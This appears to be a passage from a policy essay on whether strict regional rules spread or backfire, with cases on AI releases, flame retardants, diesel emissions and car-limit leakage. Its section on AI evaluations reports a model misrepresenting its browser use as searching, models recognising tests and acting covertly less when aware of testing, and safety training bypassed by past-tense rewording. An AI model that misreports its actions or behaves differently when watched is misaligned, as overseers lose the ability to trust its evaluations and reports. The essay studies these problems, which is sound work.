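Most of the combined duties concern tests, documents and security. If the developer sells the same model everywhere, the tests and security should benefit people everywhere. For example, if a test required by the EU code shows that a model can help make a weapon, the developer knows this about the copies it sells in India too. But the developer might respond with a filter that runs only in Europe. Someone in France could still be harmed by a weapon that the unfiltered version helped build elsewhere, so for the gravest risks a regional safeguard may not fully protect even the region that required it.

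### AI products withheld from Europe

Release decisions are the easiest thing for a company to vary by region, and companies do vary them. In June 2026 Apple announced a redesigned Siri assistant but gave no launch date for the EU. *Apple's New Siri AI Has No EU Launch Date Yet* (Park, 2026) links the delay to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, which Apple had blamed for earlier delays.

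Companies have treated the EU differently before. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had complained of receiving too little information. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-interpreting Llama models in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. The models' licence denied European companies the right to use them directly. Creating this second version took very little work, since Meta needed only one set of weights and an extra paragraph in the licence.

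Companies mostly attribute delays to competition and privacy rules, not to the AI Act's safety duties. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) likewise reports a study that attributes slower rollout to data protection law. Companies' explanations deserve some caution, because a company that dislikes a rule benefits when customers blame the rule for a delay. Apple, for example, may have had technical reasons to launch Siri in fewer places first.

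When a company withholds a product from Europe instead of improving it, Europeans avoid any dangers it has but lose its benefits, and everyone else gets the version the company would have sold anyway. A delay could help other markets if the company used the time to fix a problem in the underlying model, but by then customers there would have been using it for months.

A developer that stays out of the European market may still be bound by European law. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. This makes leaving the market less attractive for a developer with staff or operations in Europe, although the developer could still offer customers elsewhere a product that follows looser rules.

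### One process for several laws

Developers have been more willing to use the same compliance documents across jurisdictions than to release products everywhere on the same date. OpenAI uses one framework for California and the EU, and Kilpatrick advised companies to do much the same for California and New York. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the EU code, it said the safety frameworks the code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

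The cost argument explains well why a company would use one process for overlapping rules, since a second would mean more staff and more chances for the two accounts to contradict each other. But a shared process can follow the strictest rule or only the parts the rules have in common. A developer could write one framework that satisfies both California and the EU and still send a fuller version only to the EU.

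If, as Anthropic's statement suggests, the EU code built on practices the company already followed worldwide, then the code did not cause Anthropic to adopt them outside Europe. The code may still make it harder for the company to drop them, at least for models it sells in the EU.

Companies also try to make the laws more alike. This is closer to Vogel's original idea, in which companies lobbied for other places to adopt the stricter rule. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". OpenAI partly fits Vogel's pattern because it backed the Illinois bill, which includes an audit, but a company that wants uniform laws may be just as happy with a fairly lax uniform rule.

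### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast while the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that companies would sell some EU-compliant AI products abroad and that other governments would copy parts of the law. They expected the effect on companies to be strongest for certain high-risk systems, including medical devices and some tools for managing workers, and weaker for systems with more regional markets, such as credit scoring. They thought the duties most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

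Nobody can test the main part of the forecast yet. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies don't yet have to make EU-compliant versions of these products that they could also sell abroad. Medical devices were among the strongest candidates for selling the EU-compliant version worldwide, but the EU may now remove them from the Act's main duties.

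The forecast was more accurate for general-purpose models. The proposal contained no specific duties for them, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add some and that developers might then build EU requirements into models they sold worldwide. Lawmakers did add them. Large developers now use safety frameworks that serve several jurisdictions, so the EU rules have had a modest *de facto* effect on developers' documents. There is no comparable evidence that the rules changed how developers train the models they sell elsewhere.

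The two researchers thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU's rules. Three American states have since passed laws that, like the EU code, require safety frameworks and incident reports. This may be a *de jure* Brussels effect, or European and American legislators could both have borrowed from companies. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the code or the state laws existed. The link between the states is much clearer, because New York revised its law to match California's and Illinois used the same template.

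Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the United States was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU. This remains correct for federal law. But Illinois will require a yearly independent audit that the EU code does not, so the EU is no longer the strictest regulator on every duty a developer might apply worldwide.

### When the strict jurisdiction relaxes its rule

A company that follows a foreign rule by choice can stop when the rule changes. The firm that sold one version everywhere because the strict rule added only $2 a unit sells 3 million units a year in laxer places. Suppose it sells another 2 million in the strict one. If the strict jurisdiction repeals its rule, the firm can drop the safeguard from all 5 million units without making a second version, and save $10 million a year, less the cost of the change. Customers in the laxer places would lose their protection even though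 their own law hasn't changed and they had no vote on the repeal.

How quickly this happens depends on the safeguard. A developer can turn off a filter in a day, but a safeguard trained into a model usually lasts until the next model replaces it. Customers may also object. But a company that applied a strict rule abroad only because of customer demand or reputation can stop doing so even if the rule stays in force. In April 2018 Airbnb's American privacy policy let all users ask the company to erase their data. By January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions", although the GDPR had not changed.

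The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties has a similar effect on products that companies have not yet changed. A company that had planned to sell a bias-tested hiring tool everywhere from August 2026 can wait another sixteen months, which would also delay the tool for its customers in Brazil. A company that finished preparing early has already paid much of the cost, so it may well keep the safer version. But it has also learned that complying early can put it at a disadvantage against a competitor that waited. The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it doesn't weaken whatever effect the EU's duties have on frontier developers outside Europe.

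New York relaxed its RAISE Act before the duties took effect. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the revision removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

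The ban might have protected people well beyond New York, because the state contains many of the banks, law firms and media companies that buy AI services. Blocking users in New York and launching elsewhere would have been technically easy, but some developers might have preferred to fix or delay a model for the whole country rather than lose those customers. Since the revision, developers no longer have to choose between these options.

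Bradford expects that where the conditions for a Brussels effect exist, "the more stringent regulator prevails". In New York, the stricter regulator adopted the more lenient text. This doesn't refute the theory, since New York's market is far smaller than the EU's and political will is one of Bradford's conditions. But a forecast of how far a strict rule will spread also has to estimate how long politicians will keep supporting it.

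A requirement dropped in one state can also be adopted in another. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, required a yearly independent audit. Kilpatrick noted at the time that nobody had said whether the planned revision would keep the audit, and the revision removed it. A developer preparing for the New York audit could have stopped in March 2026, then needed that work again in July, when Illinois enacted its own audit requirement.

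## Whether a stricter rule lowers the actual danger

When companies apply a strict rule everywhere, they spread its mistakes as well as its benefits. For almost forty years, California had the strictest furniture fire rule in the United States, and manufacturers met it by using flame retardants, which put thousands of tonnes of chemicals into homes. When federal engineers burned treated and untreated chairs side by side, they found too little difference in fire safety to matter.

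### California's flame test for foam

Fires involving upholstered furniture cause about a quarter of deaths in American home fires, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*. A California law of the early 1970s required all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant, but did not specify how. A state bureau set the requirements in 1975 in Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). The filling, tested without its cover fabric, had to withstand a small open flame for at least 12 seconds. It also had to pass a test with a smouldering cigarette.

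No other state had such a rule. *A Proposal to Permanently Ban Flame Retardant Chemicals* (Volz, 2025) reports that manufacturers sold furniture built to TB 117 across the country because that simplified production and distribution. TB 117 did not require any particular chemical, but manufacturers usually met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. Until 2004 the main flame retardant was PentaBDE, a mixture of bromine compounds. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* estimates that the US and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. In one couch more than twenty years old, PentaBDE still made up about 4% of the foam by weight.

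### The chair-burning tests

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods, had 64 chairs built and burned to find out what makes furniture safer. *Upholstered Furniture Full Scale Chair Tests* (Mehta, 2012) describes the results. Each chair had one of four cotton fabrics and either ordinary foam or foam that met TB 117. Half the chairs also had a fire barrier, a sheet of material containing fibreglass, placed between the cover and the foam. There were four chairs for each of the 16 combinations.

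The engineers held a butane flame in the crease between the seat and the back for 70 seconds, then measured how fast each chair gave off heat. The peak rate indicates how big the fire gets, and a later peak gives people more time to escape.

Peak heat differed by about 7% between the two foams, a difference Mehta judged too small to matter in practice. Chairs with a barrier took about 3.3 times as long to reach peak heat, and that peak was usually lower. The barrier made much less difference under the heaviest fabric, a thick denim.

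The fabric on the chairs charred and split, exposing the foam to heat from the burning cover. This may be why the treated foam helped so little, since foam that can resist a small flame for 12 seconds may not resist a burning cover for long.

Mehta limits the findings to the materials tested, and all four fabrics were cotton. The 70-second flame was also much harsher than the one in TB 117. A retardant might stop a briefly held match from igniting a chair, but these tests did not examine that. They are better evidence about how a chair burns once it has caught fire.

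### Flame retardants in dust and people

PentaBDE was not chemically bound to the foam, so it escaped into household air and dust. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* cites levels of its components in Californian house dust that were 7 to 10 times as high as those in other parts of the US and Canada. Young children take in more of the dust because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths.

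The chemicals also built up in people. *Polybrominated diphenyl ether serum concentrations in a Californian population of children* cites studies that found higher blood levels in California than in other states and in Europe, and lists possible effects on hormones, the developing brain and the immune system. Concentrations in breast tissue from the San Francisco Bay Area were about 40 times those reported in Sweden, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*.

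The difference in dust levels suggests that manufacturers did not apply California's standard as uniformly as Volz's account implies. If sofas everywhere had contained the same foam, dust in Ohio should have been more like dust in California. Many manufacturers probably sold treated furniture nationwide while others kept selling untreated furniture outside California.

American producers stopped making PentaBDE in 2004, and furniture makers replaced it largely with organophosphate esters, another group of flame retardants that also escape from furniture. *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies* describes chairs that researchers built to differ only in their fire protection. Underwriters Laboratories' *Basic Facts Research on Chemical Exposure and Flammability Risks* (2019) reports that the chair with an added organophosphate released it into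 air and dust, and onto samples that simulated skin contact.

### The industry's defence

The chemical industry argues that retardants slow a fire and give people more time to escape, according to Volz. The chair tests are strong evidence against this claim when foam is treated to meet TB 117, but retardants may work better in other furniture.

Since 1988, British rules have required both the fabric and the filling of furniture to resist ignition from sources such as a match, a cigarette or the equivalent of four burning sheets of newspaper. Most manufacturers treat both with flame retardants. According to *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture*, this makes upholstery harder to ignite, but British household dust has some of the world's highest concentrations of these chemicals. The industry's case is therefore stronger where the rule covers the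 fabric, but exposure is also high.

The industry could also cite the small number of deaths from furniture fires started by small flames. CPSC's *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016) estimates about 20 such deaths a year in the US from 2011 to 2013, compared with 170 from furniture fires started by smoking materials. This may mean that TB 117's flame test was aimed at the smaller danger, or that the treated foam already in many homes had prevented some small-flame deaths. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

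### The revised test and the fibreglass ban

California replaced the standard in 2013. The new version, TB 117-2013, has no open-flame test and mainly checks whether the cover fabric resists a lit cigarette, because cigarettes cause more furniture-fire deaths than open flames do. Manufacturers can pass without using flame retardants, and reducing their use was one of the state's aims.

But the new test, TB 117-2013, may not make furniture much safer from fire. CPSC staff advised against making it a national standard. The test uses a small mock-up of fabric and foam, and the staff knew of no study showing that the result predicts how a whole chair smoulders. The standard test materials also vary from batch to batch. Most furniture probably passed a similar voluntary test already. Congress still passed a law in December 2020 making TB 117-2013 the national standard.

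In 2008 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a national rule on furniture fires, with estimated benefits of more than $400 million. Its staff then built full-size chairs with a barrier that had passed the proposed small-scale tests. They expected no smouldering, but the chairs smouldered considerably. The staff concluded that the small-scale tests did not predict how real furniture would behave in a fire, which left the estimate of benefits in doubt.

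The clearest gain from the 2013 revision is that manufacturers now use fewer flame retardants. Since 2020 California has also banned the sale of upholstered furniture containing more than 1,000 parts per million of them. From 1 January 2027 the state will ban fibreglass in fire barriers, because people may inhale the fragments. But Volz warns that manufacturers may then return to retardants, within the 1,000 parts per million limit, to pass the cigarette test.

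If the problem returns, it should be much smaller than before. The limit is 0.1% by weight, a fortieth of the concentration in the old couch. Manufacturers also have other options, such as the barriers of synthetic aramid fibres or silica-infused rayon that mattress makers already use. Still, California has restricted one fire-safety material after another because of a danger that the fire test did not measure.

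### Strictness and the choice of test

If California had required foam to resist the small flame for 24 seconds instead of 12, manufacturers would probably have added more retardant, and more of it would have ended up in dust. The chair tests give little reason to think the furniture would have been safer.

Suppose California had tested furniture by setting fire to a complete chair and limiting how quickly the fire could grow. Retardant in the foam would have done little to help a manufacturer pass, but a barrier would have helped a lot. A stricter version of this test would probably have slowed real fires.

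The main fault was therefore the choice of test. The rule's strictness made the damage worse, because manufacturers would have had little reason to use so much retardant without a compulsory pass mark. TB 117 also set no limit on chemical exposure, so the cheapest way to comply could create a new hazard.

### Chemical levels after Proposition 65 listings

Another Californian law, Proposition 65, is a more favourable case. Voters passed it in 1986, and it requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals above a risk threshold. The list has more than 850 chemicals that can cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm. The law does not ban them, but some companies would rather change a product than put a warning on it.

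Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, examined whether people's exposure fell after a chemical joined the list. They used blood and urine samples from a federal health survey of about 5,000 people a year, covering 1999 to 2016. Of the 37 chemicals they studied, 11 joined the list during that period, so the researchers could compare levels before and after, inside and outside California. Their model, in simplified form, was

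ln(level) = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *C* + *d* × (*L* × *C*) + personal characteristics

*L* is 1 after the listing and 0 before it, and *C* is 1 for Californians and 0 for everyone else. The change is *b* outside California and *b* + *d* inside it. If the law helped Californians more than other Americans, *d* should be negative.

Levels of six of the 11 chemicals fell significantly in both places. The table converts the study's rounded logarithms into approximate percentages.

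| Chemical | Where it occurs | Outside California | In California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A (BPA) | Hard plastics, can linings, till receipts | −39% | −33% |
| Benzylbutyl phthalate | Plastics | −39% | −33% |
| DEHP, a phthalate | Plastics | −33% | −33% |
| Di-n-butyl phthalate | Plastics | −33% | −26% |
| Toluene | Petrol, exhaust, solvents | −18% | −18% |
| Chloroform | Disinfected water | −18% | −18% |

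Most of these falls are large, but *d* was not significantly different from zero for any of the 11 chemicals, so the smaller falls in California in some rows could easily be due to chance.

This result is hard to interpret because companies told the researchers that they usually reformulate a product for the whole country. If so, the law also affected people in the comparison group, and *d* would be close to zero even if the law worked very well. It would also be close to zero if the law did nothing and levels fell everywhere for other reasons. Levels of 11 of the 15 chemicals that were not on the list during the study also fell, which shows that there were other causes, including federal pressure on manufacturers, lawsuits and consumer campaigns.

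The evidence that Proposition 65 reduced exposure is better for some chemicals than others. After DEHP was added to the law's list, campaigners and others brought well-publicised cases, which companies settled by agreeing to reformulate products. Knox and colleagues think the law very likely reduced exposure to DEHP. Overall, the study provides good evidence that exposure fell, but much weaker evidence that Proposition 65 caused the fall.

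Some companies seem to have replaced listed chemicals with close relatives. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, the median level of BPA fell 15%, while that of bisphenol S, an unlisted substitute, rose 20%. Total exposure may still have fallen, since a 20% rise from a low level can be smaller than a 15% fall from a high one. The survey had measured bisphenol S in only those two rounds, and the average upward trend was not statistically significant.

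The phthalates provide a longer record. Levels of di-n-butyl phthalate declined after California listed it in 2005, but the median level of the marker for an unlisted relative, diisobutyl phthalate, rose by 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16. Manufacturers also replaced DEHP with another phthalate, DiNP. California listed DiNP in 2013, and the median level of its marker then fell by 65% within one two-year survey round. Listing the substitute may therefore have helped, but it came ten years after the DEHP listing that the researchers studied. They recommend regulating closely related chemicals as a group and requiring companies to choose safer alternatives.

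California's direct rules on diesel exhaust had a clearer local effect. Diesel emissions in the state fell by 78% between 1990 and 2014, to less than half of what they would have been if California had followed the national trend. Californians also had lower levels of several diesel-related chemicals in their bodies than other Americans did.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

European limits on diesel cars were much less effective for many years. The cars emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute city air and harm the lungs. Each new EU standard, from Euro 1 onwards, set tighter limits, which manufacturers had to meet in a laboratory test. The OECD's *Real-world vehicle emissions* reports that the NOx limit fell by a factor of five between Euro 1 and Euro 5, while emissions on the road stayed roughly constant.

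Euro 6 cut the limit again, from 180 milligrams per kilometre to 80. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that Euro 6 cars tested on the road emitted about seven times the limit on average, or about 560 milligrams per kilometre. A car that kept to the older limit of 180 on the road would have emitted less than a third as much. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* reported a later study that found a smaller but still large excess.

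Some of the gap came from cheating. ICCT's *Real-World Versus Type-Approval NOx and CO2 Emissions from Diesel Cars in Europe* (2017) recounts that Volkswagen had installed an illegal "defeat device" in 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US. But manufacturers could also design emission controls to work well in the laboratory test and less well elsewhere. Separately, they could choose which national authority approved a car. A few cars in ICCT's 2014 tests did much better than the rest, so the technology for cleaner diesels already existed.

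The EU regulated trucks differently from cars. ICCT reported that modern diesel cars emitted more than twice as much NOx as modern trucks and buses, and attributed the difference largely to the rules.

Since September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a road test in which portable equipment measures their exhaust. At first the EU allowed NOx emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test. Even so, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved with the road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones, a reduction that the stricter laboratory limit alone had not achieved.

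### How well AI tests predict behaviour

These cases suggest that a stricter rule reduces harm only if the quantity it measures rises and falls with the harm, the test resembles ordinary use, and the rule covers likely substitutes. AI developers face the same problems with evaluations, the tests they run to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world.

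Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured part of this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compares two ways of forecasting how a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. The older method uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The new method, deployment simulation, uses a random sample of recent conversations. The researchers replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model and count how often the new model misbehaves.

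After each release, they checked the forecasts against real conversations, focusing on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where both methods applied, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. The difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

Developers choose difficult prompts to find serious failures, so it is not surprising that results on these prompts predict everyday behaviour badly. The prompts may still show that a dangerous failure is possible. But a rule that required a better score on them could reward a developer whose model misbehaved more often in ordinary use.

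The simulation's estimates of frequency were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information ("calculator hacking"). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce.

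For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many rates barely changed. OpenAI tested its own models with its own automated graders, so it had an interest in a good result. But it finalised its GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, and it published the failures.

### Models that recognise tests

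A language model can often recognise a test from its wording, without the special software a car needs to detect a laboratory test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

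A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends). They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, all their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

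There is direct evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being tested. A model could therefore get a better safety score by becoming better at spotting tests, which would have a similar effect to a defeat device without an engineer having to install one.

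It is sometimes harmless for a model to recognize a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. If users make the same odd request in real life, the model will probably suspect a test there too, so the evaluation still represents real use. An artificial computer system that appears only in tests is a bigger problem. To tell the two kinds of clue apart, the institute compares its test scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding assistant.

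Developers can make their tests harder to recognise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the developer's safety evaluations as in real use, except in evaluations that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is encouraging, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a study of open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of test recognition were mostly weakly related, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. A low rate of saying "this is a test" is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise tests, or that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

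### Failures that the tests do not cover

A developer can also make a model refuse the requests in a test without making it refuse similar ones. Researchers have got around safety training just by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a regulator required a model to refuse 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, a developer could train it on that list, and the model could still answer many of the same requests when they were reworded. Raising the requirement to 99.9% would not fix this, but testing the model on new wordings might.

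New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to anticipate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and checking against a fixed list of known problems would have missed it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But this is only one example of a fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence about whether the method would find rarer ones.

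The records of an AI agent's work can also reveal dangers that don't appear in its final score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies cases in which an agent did its task well but took unacceptable risks along the way. A company that looks only at the score may assume the agent is ready to use.

A regulator could require developers to publish forecasts before release and compare them with real use afterwards. The best data for this are private conversations, but storing large numbers of them raises privacy problems. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to its release. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.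 An outside auditor could use public data like this to make a rough check without seeing private chats.

Neither kind of data can reliably reveal very rare failures. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. In real use, at 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

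The American state laws mainly address catastrophes, and regulators cannot wait until after release to count those. Developers still need to look for them in advance with prompts and scenarios designed to provoke failure, which are also the tests that a model can most easily distinguish from ordinary use.

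## How gains under a strict rule are offset elsewhere

A strict rule can reduce harm where it applies but do little good overall, because harm rises elsewhere. Economists call this "leakage". Car emissions are a useful example because they are easy to add up across states.

### Two states under one national average

Suppose two states each buy 100 new cars a year from the same manufacturer. A federal rule limits the manufacturer's cars to a nationwide average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. Customers in both states would like bigger cars than this allows, so every car emits exactly 250 grams.

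Suppose one state sets its own limit of 200 grams. If the manufacturer changed nothing else, its national average would fall to 225, below the federal limit of 250. The manufacturer can therefore sell cars that emit 300 grams in the other state and still meet the federal limit. The strict state has cleaner cars, but the country's new cars emit as much as before.

The offset is complete only because the federal rule was keeping the manufacturer from selling dirtier cars. If customers in the second state were satisfied with 250-gram cars, the manufacturer would have no reason to sell them dirtier ones, and the average would stay at 225.

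Part of the gain can also remain if the state limit is much stricter. Suppose the state requires 150 grams, and customers elsewhere won't buy cars that emit more than 300. The strict state's cars emit 100 grams less than before and the other state's emit 50 grams more, so the average falls to 225. Half the gain remains, whereas none did with a limit of 200.

### The car limits of 14 states

Fourteen American states, starting with California, planned limits of this kind. Manufacturers would have had to cut greenhouse gas emissions per mile by about 30% by 2016 and 45% by 2020. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, simulated the car market to estimate how much of the gain would be offset elsewhere.

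In the simulation, seven groups of manufacturers choose the price and fuel economy of their cars and light trucks, separately for states with and without the limits. They maximise profit while meeting the state limits and the federal rule, which sets one national average for cars and another for light trucks. Households choose between new and used vehicles based on price and running costs, and owners scrap fewer old vehicles when used vehicles are worth more. The program finds the prices at which supply equals demand for each year from 2009 to 2020. The effect of the limits is the difference between a run with the state limits and one without them.

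The central case gives the strict states 41.5% of the national market, because Illinois and Delaware were planning to join. The table shows the first-year effect.

| Vehicles | Change in petrol use (millions of gallons) |
|---|---|
| New, in states with the limits | −126.9 |
| New, in other states | +90.5 |
| Used, in all states | +10.9 |
| Total | −25.5 |

About 80% of the gain disappeared. Over the whole period to 2020, the offset was about 70%. New cars in other states accounted for 65 percentage points of that, and used cars for 5. In the journal version of the study, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012) found that counting the offsets roughly doubled the cost of each ton of emissions avoided. *Interactions between State and Federal Climate Change Policies* (Goulder and Stavins, 2012) cites the same 65% and 5% from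 the journal version.

The simulation predicts dirtier cars in the other states, the opposite of what the California effect would suggest. Because manufacturers sell cleaner cars in the strict states, they can sell dirtier ones elsewhere and still meet the federal average, and they can make money by doing so.

The limits make new cars more expensive, so some households keep an old car for longer. Jacobsen and van Benthem later studied this effect with American registration and price data in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*. They also concluded that efficiency standards lose some of their benefit when used-car prices strongly affect how many cars are scrapped.

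The offset shrinks as more of the country adopts the limits, because manufacturers have fewer places left to sell inefficient cars. The percentages in this table are calculated from the simulation's figures for petrol use.

| Share of the national market under the limits | Share of the gain offset by 2020 | Cost per gallon saved |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (California alone) | 76% | $9.67 |
| 41.5% (central case) | 70% | $7.77 |
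| 70% | 54% | $4.86 |
| 100% | 24% | $2.99 |

Used cars cause the whole offset in the last row. It rises to 39% if owners respond more strongly to used-car prices.

Strict limits may also push manufacturers to invent cheaper ways of saving fuel, which they can then use in every state. In the simulation this helped little, because better technology made the federal average easier to meet and manufacturers used the extra room to sell more large vehicles. The offset through new cars nearly disappeared only when about 95% of each improvement came from new inventions, compared with the 40% assumed in the central case.

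A stricter state requirement saved more fuel. In a simplified version of the simulation, a requirement of 24.4 miles per gallon saved about 26 million gallons nationally in the first year, after an 80% offset. A requirement of 30 miles per gallon saved 193 million gallons, after a 55% offset. The offset was smaller because, as in the two-state example with a limit of 150 grams, some manufacturers beat the federal average by so much that it no longer affected what they sold elsewhere.

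Nobody could check these predictions against real sales, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal rule to a similar level and the states dropped their own limits. The predictions depend on how much the federal rule constrained manufacturers, and Goulder and colleagues cite another estimate that it cost them very little. When they assumed that it cost manufacturers nothing at the start, the offset by 2020 was still 69%, because the federal rule was due to become much stricter later.

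### Caps, averages and prices

Tradable pollution permits create the same problem. Suppose a federal programme issues permits for 1,000 tonnes of emissions a year, and one state makes its power stations emit 100 tonnes less than they otherwise would. The stations then need 100 fewer permits, so the price of permits falls and firms elsewhere buy the spare ones. National emissions stay at 1,000 tonnes. If the federal government instead charged a tax of $40 a tonne, the tax would stay the same after the state's cut, and firms elsewhere would have no new reason to emit more.

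Goulder and Stavins conclude that, in general, states' extra efforts are likely to be offset when the federal rule caps a total or lets companies average across the country, but not when it sets a fixed price. In the working-paper version, Goulder and Stavins (2010) add that states usually avoid the problem if the federal rule doesn't let manufacturers average across states. A federal limit of 250 grams on every individual car would prevent such averaging, since no one could sell a 300-gram car anywhere.

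They also describe a remedy for permit programmes, which is to let a stricter state leave the federal programme. In the two-state example, the manufacturer would then have to average 250 grams on the second state's cars alone, and none of the strict state's gain would be offset.

A price doesn't prevent every kind of offset. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, give a formula for the net effect of a local climate policy inside a wider system:

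net cut = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *W*) × local cut

*L* is the share of the local cut that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere in the system even if the price of emitting stays the same. *W* is the share of the remaining cut that is lost because the price falls. Economists call this second loss the waterbed effect, since pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. *W* is 1 under a fixed cap, 0 under a tax, and somewhere in between in many real permit systems.

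Suppose a Dutch tax on power stations cuts their emissions by 100 tonnes. The Netherlands then imports more electricity, and foreign power stations emit 40 tonnes more to produce it, so *L* is 0.4. The net cut is 60 tonnes if the wider policy is also a tax, zero if it is a fixed cap, and 30 tonnes if *W* is 0.5.

If the imported electricity comes from much dirtier power stations, *L* can exceed 1. At *L* = 1.3 and *W* = 0, the Dutch cut of 100 tonnes raises total emissions by 30 tonnes. *L* can also be negative. Subsidised wind farms, for example, reduce the need for electricity from both Dutch and foreign power stations, so the total cut is larger than the Dutch one.

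### Banned pesticides sold abroad

Harm can also move when a company sells a banned product somewhere else. Companies in the EU can still make and export some pesticides that European farmers are not allowed to use. According to Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, member states approved the export of almost 122,000 tonnes of these pesticides in 2024, up from 81,000 tonnes in 2018. Britain, the largest exporter in 2018, has since left the EU, and exports from the remaining countries more than doubled.

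Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, did the research with Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism project. Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025) reports that the 2024 export plans included 75 banned chemicals and that 71 low- and middle-income countries were due to receive them. According to Chemistry World's *EU export of pesticides banned in bloc continues to increase*, the figures come from notifications that companies must file for such exports. They therefore cover planned shipments, which may differ from what companies delivered.

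The bans did not cause all of these exports. Unearthed attributes the increase largely to newly banned chemicals, and companies may already have been exporting some of them. Suppose a company sells 1,000 tonnes of a pesticide in the EU and 1,000 tonnes abroad. The EU then bans its use, and the company's exports rise to 1,300 tonnes. Exports of banned pesticides rise from zero to 1,300 tonnes, but the ban added only 300 tonnes to what the company was already exporting. If a tonne does equal harm in both places, *L* is 0.3 and 70% of the gain remains. The offset is larger if farm workers abroad have less protective equipment.

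The EU could reduce this offset by banning the exports too. The European Commission committed to doing so in 2020 and planned to propose legislation by the end of 2023. Progress had halted by October 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025).

### How AI rules differ from the car limits

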